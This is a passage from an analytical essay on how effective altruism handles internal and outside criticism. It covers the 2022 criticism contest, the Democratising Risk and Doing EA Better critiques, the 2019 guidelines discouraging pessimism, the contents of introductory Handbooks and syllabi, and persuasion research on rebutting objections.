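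The judges gave him $1,000, though many of them disagreed with him. One commenter later counted only four of the 31 winners as criticising effective altruism itself, meaning that they gave a member reason to think less of it. That count seems too low, because it leaves out Thorstad, who attacks the main argument for putting existential risk first, and Gloor, who proposes to do without any account of the objective good.

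On the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Scott Alexander had taken nearly the opposite view from Mowshowitz. He thought organisations welcome criticism of their whole outlook because it helps them avoid specific complaints. The prizes don't fit either theory well, since the judges rewarded both corrections to spreadsheets and attacks on longtermism.

Vaintrob and colleagues did, however, caution entrants against criticising a particular person's actions or questioning their motives, especially without asking the person first, and suggested taking private complaints to CEA. This is a sensible way to prevent smears, but in the summer of 2022 the movement needed someone to question the actions of Bankman-Fried, who was paying for the contest.

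One pseudonymous entrant warned that relying on Bankman-Fried's money created conflicts of interest, and that 80,000 Hours had covered him very favourably while benefiting from his donations. The essay did not win a prize, although one judge recommended it in a comment. FTX collapsed soon after the organisers announced the winners. A prize might have led more people to ask what the movement knew about its largest new donor, although the author had not predicted fraud and a prize would not have prevented it.

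Personal ties also discourage scrutiny. According to *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who, around EA*, people publish few evaluations of longtermist organisations partly because potential evaluators share social circles with the staff they would be judging. Critics of GiveWell can dispute specific figures in its spreadsheets, but someone who doubts an AI safety group usually has to question the judgement of its staff, whom they may later meet at a conference.

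### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were early-career researchers within the community when they criticised its approach to existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that existing methods of studying the subject are "not yet fit for purpose" and may even increase the danger. They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk by the loss of a vast and technologically advanced future. They also want more democratic control over decisions about such risks, partly because people who believe everything is at stake may support extreme measures.

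In a Forum post about the paper, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining one she and Kemp had ever written. More than 20 people reviewed it, and the pair released the 28th version. She said that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising central figures could cost them EA funding, and that some had tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Other effective altruists disagreed politely and improved the paper. Many thanked Cremer and Kemp privately but did not want to be named.

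MacAskill replied that he was sorry they had gone through this and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of EA and longtermism. The organisers of the criticism contest first announced it about three months later.

Cremer does not name the scholars, so readers cannot check their side of the story, and a paper that attacks the leading approach in its field will usually get harsh reviews. She also says she does not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and she does not accuse any funder of making a threat. But researchers who believe criticism will lose them a grant have a reason to keep quiet, even if the funder would have welcomed it.

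### "Doing EA Better"

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, about ten anonymous effective altruists posted *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words that they had mostly written before the collapse. Most of them worked on existential risk. They argued that EA is very open to "shallow" criticism, which proposes technical adjustments in insiders' language, but remarkably resistant to "deep" criticism, which targets prominent people or suggests that the movement's basic methods are wrong.

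Their explanation is mostly about money. Most work in EA depends on a few funders who know one another well. Applicants notice that successful projects tend to come from people who are "value-aligned". Officially this means sharing EA's goals, but the authors think that in practice it means accepting a package of views that includes longtermism and utilitarianism. An applicant with a critical idea cannot know how one funder will react, or whether that funder will mention it to the others, so the safest choice is to propose something else. Funders who sincerely promise to welcome criticism do not change this, because applicants cannot test the promise without risking their income.

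The authors also say that effective altruists defer to leaders. They think this happens because members treat intelligence as a single quantity that a few people have most of, and so trust those few on almost anything. The Forum reinforces this deference by giving established users stronger votes, some worth 16 ordinary ones, and by hiding comments with low scores. A new member who sees a score of −5 might assume that most voters disliked the comment, even if most voted for it and a few senior users outvoted them.

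The main reforms that Cremer and the anonymous authors proposed between them were:

- break up the largest funding bodies and find money from outside EA and the technology industry
- pay for deep criticism and protect whistle-blowers
- publish how funders reach their decisions, and give ordinary members some control over them
- give every Forum user one equal vote and stop hiding unpopular comments
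- send important research to outside experts for review, and hire people with different training and opinions

Funding remains concentrated, with Coefficient Giving by far the largest source. Effective Ventures did decide to split up, though FTX's collapse had given it other reasons. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* expresses surprise at how little public discussion Cremer's proposals received after the collapse.

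Opponents of the funding reforms made the strong argument that the community does not own its donors' money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna can give theirs to anyone they like, and members cannot vote themselves a share of it. This is a good reply to the demand for control over funding, but not to the demand for paid criticism, because a funder could give a small part of its budget to independent judges and promise not to ask who had applied.

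A researcher at a leading EA organisation doubted the charge and asked for other cases in which critics had suffered serious consequences. The anonymous authors answered that there are few examples because fear stops people from publishing criticism. They may be right, in which case the lack of examples doesn't count against them and the question needs other evidence. Thorstad's career is some evidence on the other side, since he has attacked longtermists' central calculations and still edited a book with Greaves. An anonymous survey asking grant-holders what they had decided not to publish would be more informative than either his career or the lack of examples.

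### The 2019 guidelines on pessimism

Knutsson (2019) gives the most detailed account of pressure on a particular idea, in an essay on troubling behaviour in effective altruism and existential risk circles. He had worked at the Foundational Research Institute and was a doctoral student in Stockholm when he wrote it. He also complains that a syllabus from the Centre for Effective Altruism was one-sided.

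On 18 July 2019 Stefan Torges, who helped run the closely linked Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), sent him two unpublished sets of guidelines. Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, had written one, which listed endorsements from 80,000 Hours, CEA, Open Philanthropy, Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and others. Torges, Gloor and two colleagues had written the other, for people who discuss the long-term future from a suffering-focused perspective. That month Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators.

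Knutsson quotes the EAF guidelines at length, using a September version that he suspects had been softened after he objected. They encouraged writers not to promote the belief that the future will probably contain more bad than good, and to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks instead. Anyone determined to discuss that belief should go "beyond academic norms" in presenting arguments against pessimism, with Beckstead's doctoral thesis among the suggested references. The guidelines covered everything from social media to scholarly publications. Knutsson understood them as binding on people EAF employed or funded, and as advice to everyone else. He quotes very little of Beckstead's document, so it is unclear what its endorsers had agreed to.

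On 26 July Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world-destruction argument, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, Torges dropped the matter, and the paper came out under its original title. Knutsson then asked the institute to remove him from its website.

His more serious accusations rest on weaker evidence:

| Claim | Knutsson's basis for it |
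|---|---|
| EAF discouraged people from promoting pessimism about the future | Quotations from its guidelines |
| The two documents were part of a "coordinated effort" | A quotation from Torges's message |
| Beckstead was involved in the advice about pessimism | What he gathered from a conversation |
| Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines | What he gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager |
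| The grant was partly meant to silence pessimists | A question he raises because of the timing and the people involved |
| Beckstead may have exaggerated the risk of violence to spread his own views | Speculation about motives |

That autumn Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. A staff member replied that they had nothing to add to the public page about the grant. Torges also declined to answer. The refusals look bad because both organisations advertised their openness, but many organisations refuse to discuss grants, and the refusals don't prove that this one depended on the guidelines. But Knutsson published without first asking the people he criticised for comment, and had to correct a separate claim about ghostwriting.

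### The case for the guidelines

The EAF authors gave two reasons, and both deserve more consideration than Knutsson gives them. One was that people who hold certain beliefs, including that the future will be bad overall, are especially likely to do harm. Hardly any readers of a philosophy essay are dangerous, but someone who becomes convinced that suffering outweighs everything, and that the future will mostly contain suffering, is close to R. N. Smart's conclusion that it would be right to kill everyone. Negative utilitarians have good practical reasons to reject violence, but an unstable reader may not consider them. Work on s-risks does not require pessimism, since someone who expects a happy future can still want to prevent its worst parts. Writers could therefore leave out the dangerous claim without doing much harm to their cause.

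Knutsson accepts that it would be fine to ask authors to write in a way that does not encourage extremists. He doubts that this was the whole motive, because several of the endorsers had promoted utilitarian or consequentialist views, which can also justify killing if the results are good enough. His complaint about consistency is fair and implies that optimists should take equal care, but it does not show that the danger from pessimists is imaginary.

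The other reason was cooperation, since suffering-focused effective altruists are a small minority and a public fight with the majority could harm their cause more than a compromise would. Torges told Knutsson that EAF would do less to promote pessimism and concern about s-risks, but that authors with larger readerships would take its concerns into account. EAF had already commented on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Torges called the exchange a "win-win outcome", and it could well have reduced suffering if a few paragraphs in those works reached many more readers than EAF's own essays.

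Knutsson also recalls that Gloor and MacAskill had earlier discussed a compromise in which effective altruists would treat suffering as two or three times as important as happiness. He does not know whether they agreed on anything, and thinks nobody should settle such questions in private.

Compromise between groups with different values is reasonable, but this one had two faults. Open Philanthropy was a possible funder of EAF, so the two sides did not bargain as equals, whatever the grant's purpose. The agreement could also mislead readers who had no part in it. If they found no pessimists in the literature, they might conclude that the view had few defenders, without knowing that some had agreed to keep quiet.

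EAF could have avoided the second fault by publishing its guidelines. That would have drawn some attention to pessimism, but philosophers were already defending it in journals and seminars. Authors could still have chosen to write carefully, and their readers would have known why.

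## What introductory reading lists have included and left out

Most newcomers to effective altruism read what somebody has chosen for them, usually CEA's Effective Altruism Handbook. In *Request for public input*, CEA staff guess that thousands of people use it every year, many of them in courses run by local and university groups. Most newcomers will never hear of private guidelines like EAF's or work through the hundreds of critical posts on the EA Forum.

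### The 2018 dispute

Ryan Carey edited the first Handbook in 2015. In 2018 Max Dalton of CEA replaced it with a collection of essays and conference talks that he had compiled with Stefan Schubert. One commenter on the Forum counted the pages on particular causes and found that 45.7% were about AI. More than half the length of the articles on global poverty and animals was about reasons not to choose those causes. Only 16% of respondents to the movement's survey had ranked AI first. Among respondents who worked full-time for non-profits, 11% ranked AI first and 44% poverty.

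Another commenter instead counted staff at organisations that posted updates in the EA newsletter. About 66% worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22% on global poverty and 12% on animals. Most of the far-future staff probably worked on AI, so giving AI 45% of the handbook's pages would roughly match what full-time effective altruists did. The commenter doubted that a headcount should decide what goes into a handbook, but thought the most involved people favoured AI because they knew the arguments better.

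Others objected that the headcount left out anyone who had gone to work for Oxfam or a government, since neither has reason to post in an EA newsletter. This is a serious flaw because effective altruists who care about poverty can easily find jobs at large institutions outside the movement, while people worried about AI in 2018 mostly had to work inside it. A count of EA staff would therefore overstate the share of effective altruists working on the far future, even if equal numbers worked on poverty.

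Dalton said he had included several articles on AI because it was unfamiliar and easy to misunderstand. That is a good reason to explain AI at length, but it doesn't justify using half of the poverty article to argue against working on poverty. He apologised for how the articles on poverty and animals had come across and for not consulting more widely, and promised to make clear that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had chosen the contents. He also planned to add four pieces, including one on the evidence for deworming and one on open questions in animal advocacy. CEA then changed its leadership, launched a new Forum and postponed the next edition without setting a date. In *Our mistakes*, CEA accepts that the 2018 Handbook claimed to represent the movement but "actually represented the views of some of CEA's staff".

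People on the Forum argued mainly about the balance between causes, and much less about whether the Handbook should include EA's critics. One commenter wanted it to cover s-risks alongside existential risks, and suggested publishing nearly identical Handbooks in every language so that CEA in English and EAF in German would not present EA differently.

### "What Might We Be Missing?"

The third edition had a whole chapter of criticism, *What Might We Be Missing?*, posted in January 2021. It had four essential readings:

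- an article on the most common objections from outside the movement
- Kuhn's 2013 critique
- the replies to Singer in *Boston Review*
- Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugger

The further reading included Fodor's argument that EA is an ideology and two essays by Wiblin defending the movement.

A critic of the second edition complained that none of the essential readings criticized longtermism, although the Handbook gave it several chapters. The former CEA employee who had put the edition together replied that he had only ever seen people use the Pascal's mugger story against longtermists. But that story is about tiny probabilities, and someone can reject longtermism for a simpler reason, because they think we can hardly influence the far future at all. He agreed that the chapter should have covered this objection. He had not noticed the gap because both of the discussion groups he led had talked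 about the objection anyway.

He had asked four people from global development and animal welfare for advice, and two sent useful comments. In the same discussion, a CEA staff member said that CEA aimed to be about 70–80% longtermist. The critic did not remember seeing that figure in any earlier post. Readers who think CEA's handbook describes the whole movement would want to know about this target.

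CEA published a fourth edition of the handbook in August 2022. Dalton, Rothman and CEA Groups Team (2022), in *Give us feedback on the new version of the Effective Altruism Handbook!*, say they consulted about 15 people, including critics of earlier editions. They estimated that half the new content was about general principles, 30% about longtermism and existential risk, 10% about animals and 10% about global health. Longtermist causes therefore got 60% of the space given to causes. The editors wanted to reflect the views of people with long experience of EA, and believed those people would give longtermist causes more than 60% of future resources. In the 2024 survey, however, highly engaged respondents would have given them only 38.9%. The editors may still have been right in 2022, since they were consulting a narrower group and opinions may have changed after FTX collapsed.

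### The Handbook in 2026

In May 2026 *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook* had 91 posts in eight chapters, with a total reading time of nearly 11 hours:

| Chapter | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The effectiveness mindset | 90 | 14% |
| 2. Global poverty and differences in impact | 130 | 20% |
| 3. Animals and impartial concern | 67 | 10% |
| 4. Existential risks, including pandemics | 49 | 7% |
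| 5. Longtermism and the future | 67 | 10% |
| 6. AI, including s-risks | 96 | 15% |
| 7. Criticism and reflection | 105 | 16% |
| 8. Putting the ideas into practice | 51 | 8% |
| Total | 655 | 100% |

The three chapters on long-term risks now take up 52% of the reading time on causes, compared with 32% for poverty and 16% for animals. This split is much closer to survey respondents' views than the 2018 edition's was, though the poverty chapter also teaches general methods.

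The 16% figure for criticism is misleading, because little of that chapter's core reading is criticism. The chapter's contents page, *What do you think?*, lists short pieces on weighing evidence and forming independent opinions, then one "recent critique of effective altruism", followed by a long list of less common causes to skim and a 90-minute exercise. In a local group's copy of that page, the critique is Nielsen's *Notes on Effective Altruism*, which takes about 20 minutes to read. If CEA still uses it, that critique makes up about 3% of the Handbook's reading time.

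The exercise partly makes up for this by asking readers to look for the strongest case against an idea that surprised them but that they now accept, and then the strongest case for an idea they doubt. One reader used it to complain that the Handbook itself hardly ever recommends textbooks and relies on blog posts and EA websites, which makes the movement's theory look shallow.

### The optional critics

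The other critics are on an optional list, published by the EA Handbook (2022), in *More to explore on 'What do you think?'*. In August 2026 it had 39 different entries, which would take about nine hours to read or watch. Going by their titles and the list's own notes, they can be sorted roughly by main target:

| Main target | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The principle of doing the most good | 6 | Karnofsky on maximising, the repugnant conclusion |
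| Methods | 8 | Srinivasan's review, Greaves on cluelessness |
| The movement | 9 | Kuhn's critique, an essay on deference |
| Several of these | 6 | Nielsen, Fodor |
| None: replies to critics | 5 | Wiblin (twice), CEA |
| None: advice on thinking | 5 | How to act under moral uncertainty |

Several of the entries on the principle are really objections to utilitarianism. One is about the "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much happiness from everything it consumes that utilitarians would have to give it all they have. Someone who isn't a utilitarian can accept that objection and remain an effective altruist. The list leaves out Crary's attack on the idea of "the most good", which would be harder to avoid.

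Only about six entries are criticisms of EA by outsiders. They are Srinivasan's review, Nielsen's essay, the *Boston Review* replies, a separate entry for Gabriel's reply, and two essays called *Towards Ineffective Altruism* and *Effective Altruism: Not Effective and Not Altruistic*. Together they take a little over an hour and a half to read, less than a fifth of the total. Most of the other critical entries are by members of the movement or people who work closely with it. Members often know its faults best, as Kuhn did, but they are less likely than outsiders to think the whole project is a mistake.

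The list is also getting old. About ten entries date from 2015 or earlier, and the newest seems to be a 2023 talk on the lessons of 2022. Cian M, who works at CEA, reported that in a later revision the editors replaced some critiques of free spending with readings on "naive consequentialism", which usually means breaking ordinary moral rules because a rough calculation seems to favour it. FTX had made that danger obvious. The editors changed less than they had expected, partly because they received contradictory advice.

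This list leaves out *Democratising Risk*, *Doing EA Better*, Thorstad's work on existential risk and Wenar's article in *Wired*. Thorstad's work might appear elsewhere in the Handbook, because each chapter has had its own optional section of criticism since 2022. Wenar attacks the movement as a whole, so his article belongs on the general list.

The list also has nothing for or against negative utilitarianism. The closest material is a general invitation to explore "other ethical systems" and the repugnant conclusion, which is a problem with adding up happiness. The list presents that problem without a suffering-focused alternative. The Handbook does introduce s-risks in its chapter on AI, so a newcomer can learn about them without hearing that some effective altruists think preventing them matters more than preventing extinction.

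Few people will read much of the optional list. *New intro fellowship program curriculum* tells groups to expect participants to spend 2 to 2.5 hours preparing for each session, including the exercise. Readers who want a shorter list can use the Forum's topic page, *Criticism of effective altruism*. Its further reading includes Kuhn and Nielsen, but also McMahan, who mostly answers critics, and an essay by Abraham Rowe about critiques he would like to read.

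### University courses

University teachers have more time and can assume more background. The Global Priorities Institute's 13-week syllabus, written for undergraduates who have already studied some ethics, assigns critics with the arguments they dispute. In the first week, students read Singer alongside Thomas Pogge, who argues that rich countries harm the poor through unjust global institutions. The following week they read Travis Timmerman's *Sometimes There Is Nothing Wrong With Letting A Child Drown*. Later they read Lenman on cluelessness and Greaves's reply.

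The syllabus does not always balance opposing views. In the week on institutions, Berkey's defence of EA is a core reading, while Srinivasan's criticism is optional. The week on longtermism includes no direct critic of the view, though the earlier week on cluelessness covers one of the main objections. The week on population ethics includes no defence of negative utilitarianism. The syllabus does include Arrhenius and Bykvist, who have placed themselves in "the negative utilitarian family", but Arrhenius's reading is about the repugnant conclusion and Bykvist's is about whether utilitarianism is too demanding. The institute asks readers whether it has underrepresented any view.

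Chow and Mattsson (2024) leave most of the criticism in their National University of Singapore course, *Effective Altruism in Theory and Practice*, until the end. In week 13, straight after a guest lecture by Singer, they assign Srinivasan's review and an article by Dylan Matthews on how EA "let Sam Bankman-Fried happen". Wenar is supplementary reading, along with a set of rebuttals by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours. Mattsson tells students that Open Philanthropy, whose approach the course discusses in detail, has funded one of his research projects.

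The criticisms come too late to have much effect on students' written work. The last quiz is in week 11, and the essay is due at the end of week 13. For the essay, students either evaluate a real project "from an effective altruist perspective" or propose one of their own, so neither option requires them to consider whether that perspective is right. They do discuss the criticisms in a tutorial. Chow and Mattsson also include some dissent earlier, by requiring students to read Halstead and Hillebrandt's case for economic growth in week 7.

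A single class can still give critics a fair share of the reading. For one class in 2016, Pomona College's course *Effective Altruism* assigned the whole *Boston Review* debate, with special attention to Singer, Acemoglu, Deaton and Gabriel, among others. Most of the writers singled out disagreed with Singer.

### A journalist's list

The Economist's *What to read to understand "effective altruism"* (2022) was written for the general public. Two of its eight main recommendations, Srinivasan and Nielsen, are critical, a much larger share than in the Handbook's core reading. It also lists Scott Alexander's critical review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Of its eleven recommendations, including the extras, three deal largely with AI or existential risk, and none is mainly about animals or the evidence for particular health charities. The list names Bankman-Fried as one of the wealthy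 technologists who had increased EA's influence, and it came out in August, less than three months before his company FTX collapsed.

Srinivasan's review appears on the current Handbook's optional list, in both university courses and in The Economist, so she is the closest thing newcomers have to a standard outside critic. She wrote it in 2015, when the movement was smaller, before FTX and before the movement's largest funder was spending half its money on catastrophic risks. Newcomers who read only her review won't learn what the movement has done since.

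### Knutsson's charge

Knutsson accuses CEA of promoting its own trustees through a syllabus it compiled as inspiration for university lecturers. He quotes the module on the far future and existential risk, which lists seven texts, and says that half are by CEA trustees. The actual number is three, by Beckstead, Greaves and Ord, who all also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. But two more are by Bostrom, who led the institute, and another is by Jason Matheny, who had once been affiliated with it. The seventh, a newspaper article by the astronomer Martin Rees, is the only one from outside this circle.

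CEA could reply that few other people had written much about existential risk at the time, so any fair reading list would include Bostrom, Beckstead and Ord. That is a reasonable defence of the texts on reducing risk, but a weaker one for population ethics, which the module was also meant to cover, because philosophers elsewhere had been arguing about it for decades. Knutsson names David Benatar, Christoph Fehige and Clark Wolf as pessimists whom CEA could have included. Greaves's text surveys the field, so students would read about some rival views, but only in her summary.

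One module cannot show that the whole syllabus was one-sided, and nobody has shown that self-promotion was the motive. People who compile reading lists naturally start with authors they know and admire. Whatever the reason, students are affected in much the same way, and Knutsson gives other examples. The 2018 Handbook's section on the long-term future had only two texts, one by Beckstead. Todd's 2017 essay for 80,000 Hours on the value of the future recommended only Bostrom, Beckstead and Ord as further reading. Michael Plant, then a doctoral student in philosophy, called the essay "woefully one-sided and uncharitable towards person-affecting views".

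In 2016 MacAskill asked Pablo Stafforini, who worked with him, to compile a list of EA readings for a wealthy philanthropist. Stafforini decided to expand the list for the public and asked for suggestions, because he thought it had too much from GiveWell and too little from EAF. Knutsson proposed Tomasik's essay on the risks of astronomical future suffering, and Stafforini replied that he had added it. When Knutsson checked the list later, most recently in March 2018, he could not find the essay. He does not accuse Stafforini of removing it, and nobody has explained why it was missing.

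## Should newcomers be given the critics and dissenters?

Few people can have noticed that Stafforini's list left out Tomasik's essay, because people rarely notice the absence of an essay they have never heard of. Newcomers who rely on a reading list made by effective altruists are likewise unlikely to notice which critics it leaves out.

### The case for including them

1. Introductory courses encourage people to make large decisions, such as changing career or giving away a tenth of their income.
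2. People who encourage others to make a large decision should help them make it well.
3. When advocates choose the reading, they pick a biased sample of the arguments.
4. Readers can correct for that bias only if they know the main objections.
5. So introductory courses should include the main objections.

The first premise describes what organisers hope for more than what usually happens, since most people who try a course do neither. Those who do either have a lot at stake. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and gives away a tenth of it for forty years will give $240,000.

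The second premise is hard for EA organisers to reject because they present themselves as advisers, and an adviser, unlike a car dealer, has a duty to pass on the bad reviews. The third premise doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. The Handbook editor who left out critics of longtermism had not noticed the gap.

The fourth premise is easier to doubt, because a reader who knows that advocates made the list can trust it less. But that reader will then distrust everything on it equally, bed nets as much as calculations about 10²⁴ future people, although critics have much stronger objections to the calculations. Readers who know the objections can tell which claims to doubt more.

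Newcomers could also find critics on their own, and in 2026 many will hear from some of them anyway, including the White House. If a course leaves critics out, its students may therefore know only the weakest criticisms.

Including the critics also helps keep newcomers' trust. Someone who takes the pledge and learns a year later that Bankman-Fried's colleagues had warned EA leaders about him may wonder what else the course left out, and start to doubt the true things it taught. The movement also needs people who can find its mistakes. A course can teach newcomers to look for them, even if few will find anything like the Happier Lives Institute's deworming correction in their first month.

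### Students who walked away

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (Hawking, 2022) explains why Hawking and several friends never joined an EA student group. One friend took an introductory course at another university. In the first session, the organisers asked for criticism and thanked him for his, but they did not answer it to his satisfaction and then built on the claims he had disputed. Another friend decided after one talk that it was impossible to be only partly involved. Other students told Hawking that EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income in exchange for joining the gang.

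Some organisers introduced EA by reading from scripts, and recorded details of conversations in contact-tracking software without asking. One admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, he would "kind of want to" play them.

Hawking imagines what such methods do to two students. Alice has argued with communists and crypto enthusiasts, so she is used to hearing arguments from strangers that she can't immediately answer. The 10% pledge reminds her of a church tithe. She disputes some assumptions, is thanked but gets no answers, and is unimpressed. Bob feels aimless and secretly wants someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him, and he wants them to be true. An organiser whose success depends on producing committed members will spend more time with Bob. If this happens in every group for years, the movement will have too few people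 who notice bad arguments.

This is anecdotal, as one commenter objected. Alice and Bob are invented, and one could just as easily invent a sceptic who joins and a believer who goes to another stall. Another commenter, who had organised EA groups in Cambridge since 2015, described a freshers' fair where people at a neighbouring table overheard about ten groups of three call EA a cult. Those students were only 1% to 2% of the ones who passed, but most people who think such things don't say them within earshot. Hawking suggests offering pizza to people who quit the course in exchange for their reasons, which would be a cheap way to learn more.

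The complaint has continued since the rapid growth of 2022 ended. In May 2026, hbesceli argued in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* that CEA focuses too much on growth, and that there are serious reasons to worry that EA has become more ideological and less interested in finding the truth.

Hawking's friend needed an answer. Adding critics to the reading would not have been enough to keep him, since his organisers had already asked for criticism. A good written reply would have given him something to argue with, and if nobody had one, the organisers could have said so before going on.

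### Time, old critics and first impressions

A participant who prepares for about two hours a week cannot read everything, so each critic takes time from other reading. People also need to understand an idea before they can judge an attack on it. Thorstad's arithmetic means little to someone who has never seen the case for longtermism. This justifies placing each critic after the idea they criticize, but not leaving them all out. Adding an hour of critics' writing would raise their share of the Handbook's reading time from about 3% to 11%.

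Many critiques are weak or, like Srinivasan's 2015 review, partly out of date. Editors can replace old critiques with newer ones. They have a special reason to avoid weak ones, because a reader who sees through a few bad objections may assume there are no good ones.

CEA has a more general worry about first impressions. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compares spreading EA to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. Philosophers and careers advisers had written at length about earning to give, covering matters such as who would otherwise take the job. Journalists turned this into "Join Wall Street. Save the world." According to Vaughan, how well an idea survives depends on:

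- how many ideas the speaker can cover
- how much detail they can add
- whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds
- whether the speaker can learn from the response and adjust

A political argument on Twitter does badly on all of these, and a long private conversation does well. Vaughan combines this with another model from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building*, in which people differ in how much they know about a set of ideas and how much they like them. A distorted account may teach people that EA exists while putting them off it for good. So CEA moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts, conferences and local groups.

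A weekly discussion group does well on every item in Vaughan's list, so it is one of the best places for beginners to meet a critic. Someone could still use this model to argue for keeping critics away from them, because a student who first hears of EA as "a dangerous cult" may never find out what it is. Vaughan assumes that many people would like EA if they understood it. That may be true, but an organiser who believes it too firmly will treat every rejection as a misunderstanding. Critics' ideas lose detail in the retelling too, especially when opponents retell them.

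### Bleak ideas and vulnerable readers

Some dissenting views could harm readers. A depressed reader may take the claim that no happiness can make up for agony as a judgment on their own life. A very few readers might become dangerous to others, and this risk was one reason for the 2019 guidelines on pessimism.

In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI called it terrorism. The following month federal prosecutors charged a second man with supplying chemicals for the bomb. They said both men held "anti-natalist" and "pro-mortalist" views, roughly that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. The prosecutors did not accuse either man of links to effective altruism.

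A strict negative utilitarian would agree that not existing is better than almost any actual life, so the resemblance is real. But suffering-focused writers, including Tomasik and Vinding, have long argued against violence and for cooperation with people who hold other values. We cannot tell from one attack how much a person's reading contributes to violence. Anyone can also find these ideas online without taking a course.

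Course organisers can teach that suffering may deserve extra weight without making beginners read about whether to destroy the world. They can explain in the same session why negative utilitarians reject violence, and tell participants where to find help if the subject distresses them. Newcomers who find these views on their own online don't get this guidance.

### What happens when a course answers its critics

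Suppose a course includes critics and answers each of them. That looks fairer than leaving them out, but it may also be more persuasive.

Researchers have compared one-sided messages with messages that mention objections. In a 1999 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments, Daniel O'Keefe separated messages that rebut the objections from messages that only mention them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports his results as correlations. To make these easier to picture, the last column shows what each would mean if half of all readers were persuaded:

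| Message compared with a one-sided one | Studies | Average correlation | Persuaded, against one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises objections and rebuts them | 42 | 0.08 | 54% against 46% |
| Raises objections without rebutting them | 65 | −0.05 | 47.5% against 52.5% |

*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 different messages. Messages that rebutted objections did best, one-sided messages came second, and messages that raised objections without answering them did worst.

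These differences are small and unreliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) pooled all 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, and the two effects cancelled out to an average of −0.002. They estimated that a new study's result would probably fall between −0.28 and 0.27. At one end of that range, a message that mentions objections would persuade about 64% of readers and a one-sided message 36%, and at the other end the figures would be reversed. So nobody can promise that answering critics will help a particular reading list win more converts.

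Rebuttals seem to matter more later, when someone attacks what the reader has come to believe. The psychologist William McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students with health advice that nearly everyone accepted, such as having a chest X-ray every year. Students read arguments for the advice, or two objections with detailed refutations, or both. Then they read a strong attack, which used either the objections they had seen refuted or new ones. Without any reading, their average belief was 12.44 on a 15-point scale. After the attack it was:

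| Read before the attack | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Supporting arguments alone did little to protect students against objections. Refutations protected them almost completely against objections they had already seen, but not at all against new ones. Only students who had read both supporting arguments and refutations resisted both familiar and new objections fairly well.

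Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated another of McGuire's early experiments with 679 Dutch students, who read about antibiotics and spending on education. The attack came two to seven days later:

| First reading | Belief before the attack | Belief after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections with refutations | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
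| Nothing | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

Refutations outperformed supporting arguments by about half a standard deviation (*f* = 0.26) and no reading by about two-fifths (*f* = 0.21). For antibiotics alone, refutations were not significantly better than no reading. Before the attack, students who had read refutations were slightly *less* convinced than those who had read only supporting arguments. An organiser who surveyed participants at the end of a session would therefore think the one-sided reading had worked better, and would not see how those participants responded to a critic.

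The students in these experiments started with beliefs they hardly doubted, and Fransen and colleagues excluded anyone whose belief was too weak. The results therefore apply more to someone who has nearly finished an EA course than to someone at the first session. Near the end of the course, participants have read several weeks of supporting arguments and perhaps some answered objections, the combination that gave McGuire's students the broadest protection.

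That is welcome if EA is right. But McGuire's refutations protected his students' belief that healthy people should have a chest X-ray every year, which doctors no longer recommend. The refutations would have worked just as well for any belief the students took for granted.

### What would make a list fair

Anyone who defends a view should answer its critics, and *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* treats this as part of honest argument. A list of objections becomes advocacy when the same people choose both the objections and the replies, because they will tend to choose objections they can answer. McGuire did this deliberately when he wrote the messages for his experiment.

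Newcomers should therefore read critics in their own words. Someone who knows Crary only from Chappell's reply could easily miss her deeper claim, that there is no total amount of good to measure. Editors could also ask critics which of their own texts they would choose, since Thorstad, for example, probably knows better than CEA's staff which of his papers is the strongest. They could also ask each critic which reply is hardest to answer.

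The list should end with the critic when the best reply fails or nobody has written one. By O'Keefe's averages, this would persuade 47.5% of readers instead of 52.5%, a small loss for an organisation that says it wants people to reach their own conclusions.

A fair list also needs critics of the movement's aim, methods and conduct, and a dissenter with a different view of what to do. Otherwise a newcomer could read six essays on bed nets without learning about FTX. Editors should review the list every year and publish their reasons for including or dropping texts.

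CEA could test such a list by giving it to a random half of its new groups. After a year, it could ask everyone who started, including those who quit, what they believe, what they have done and whether they feel misled. Persuasion experiments cannot answer these questions because they don't measure whether people were right to agree with a message.

### A worked list

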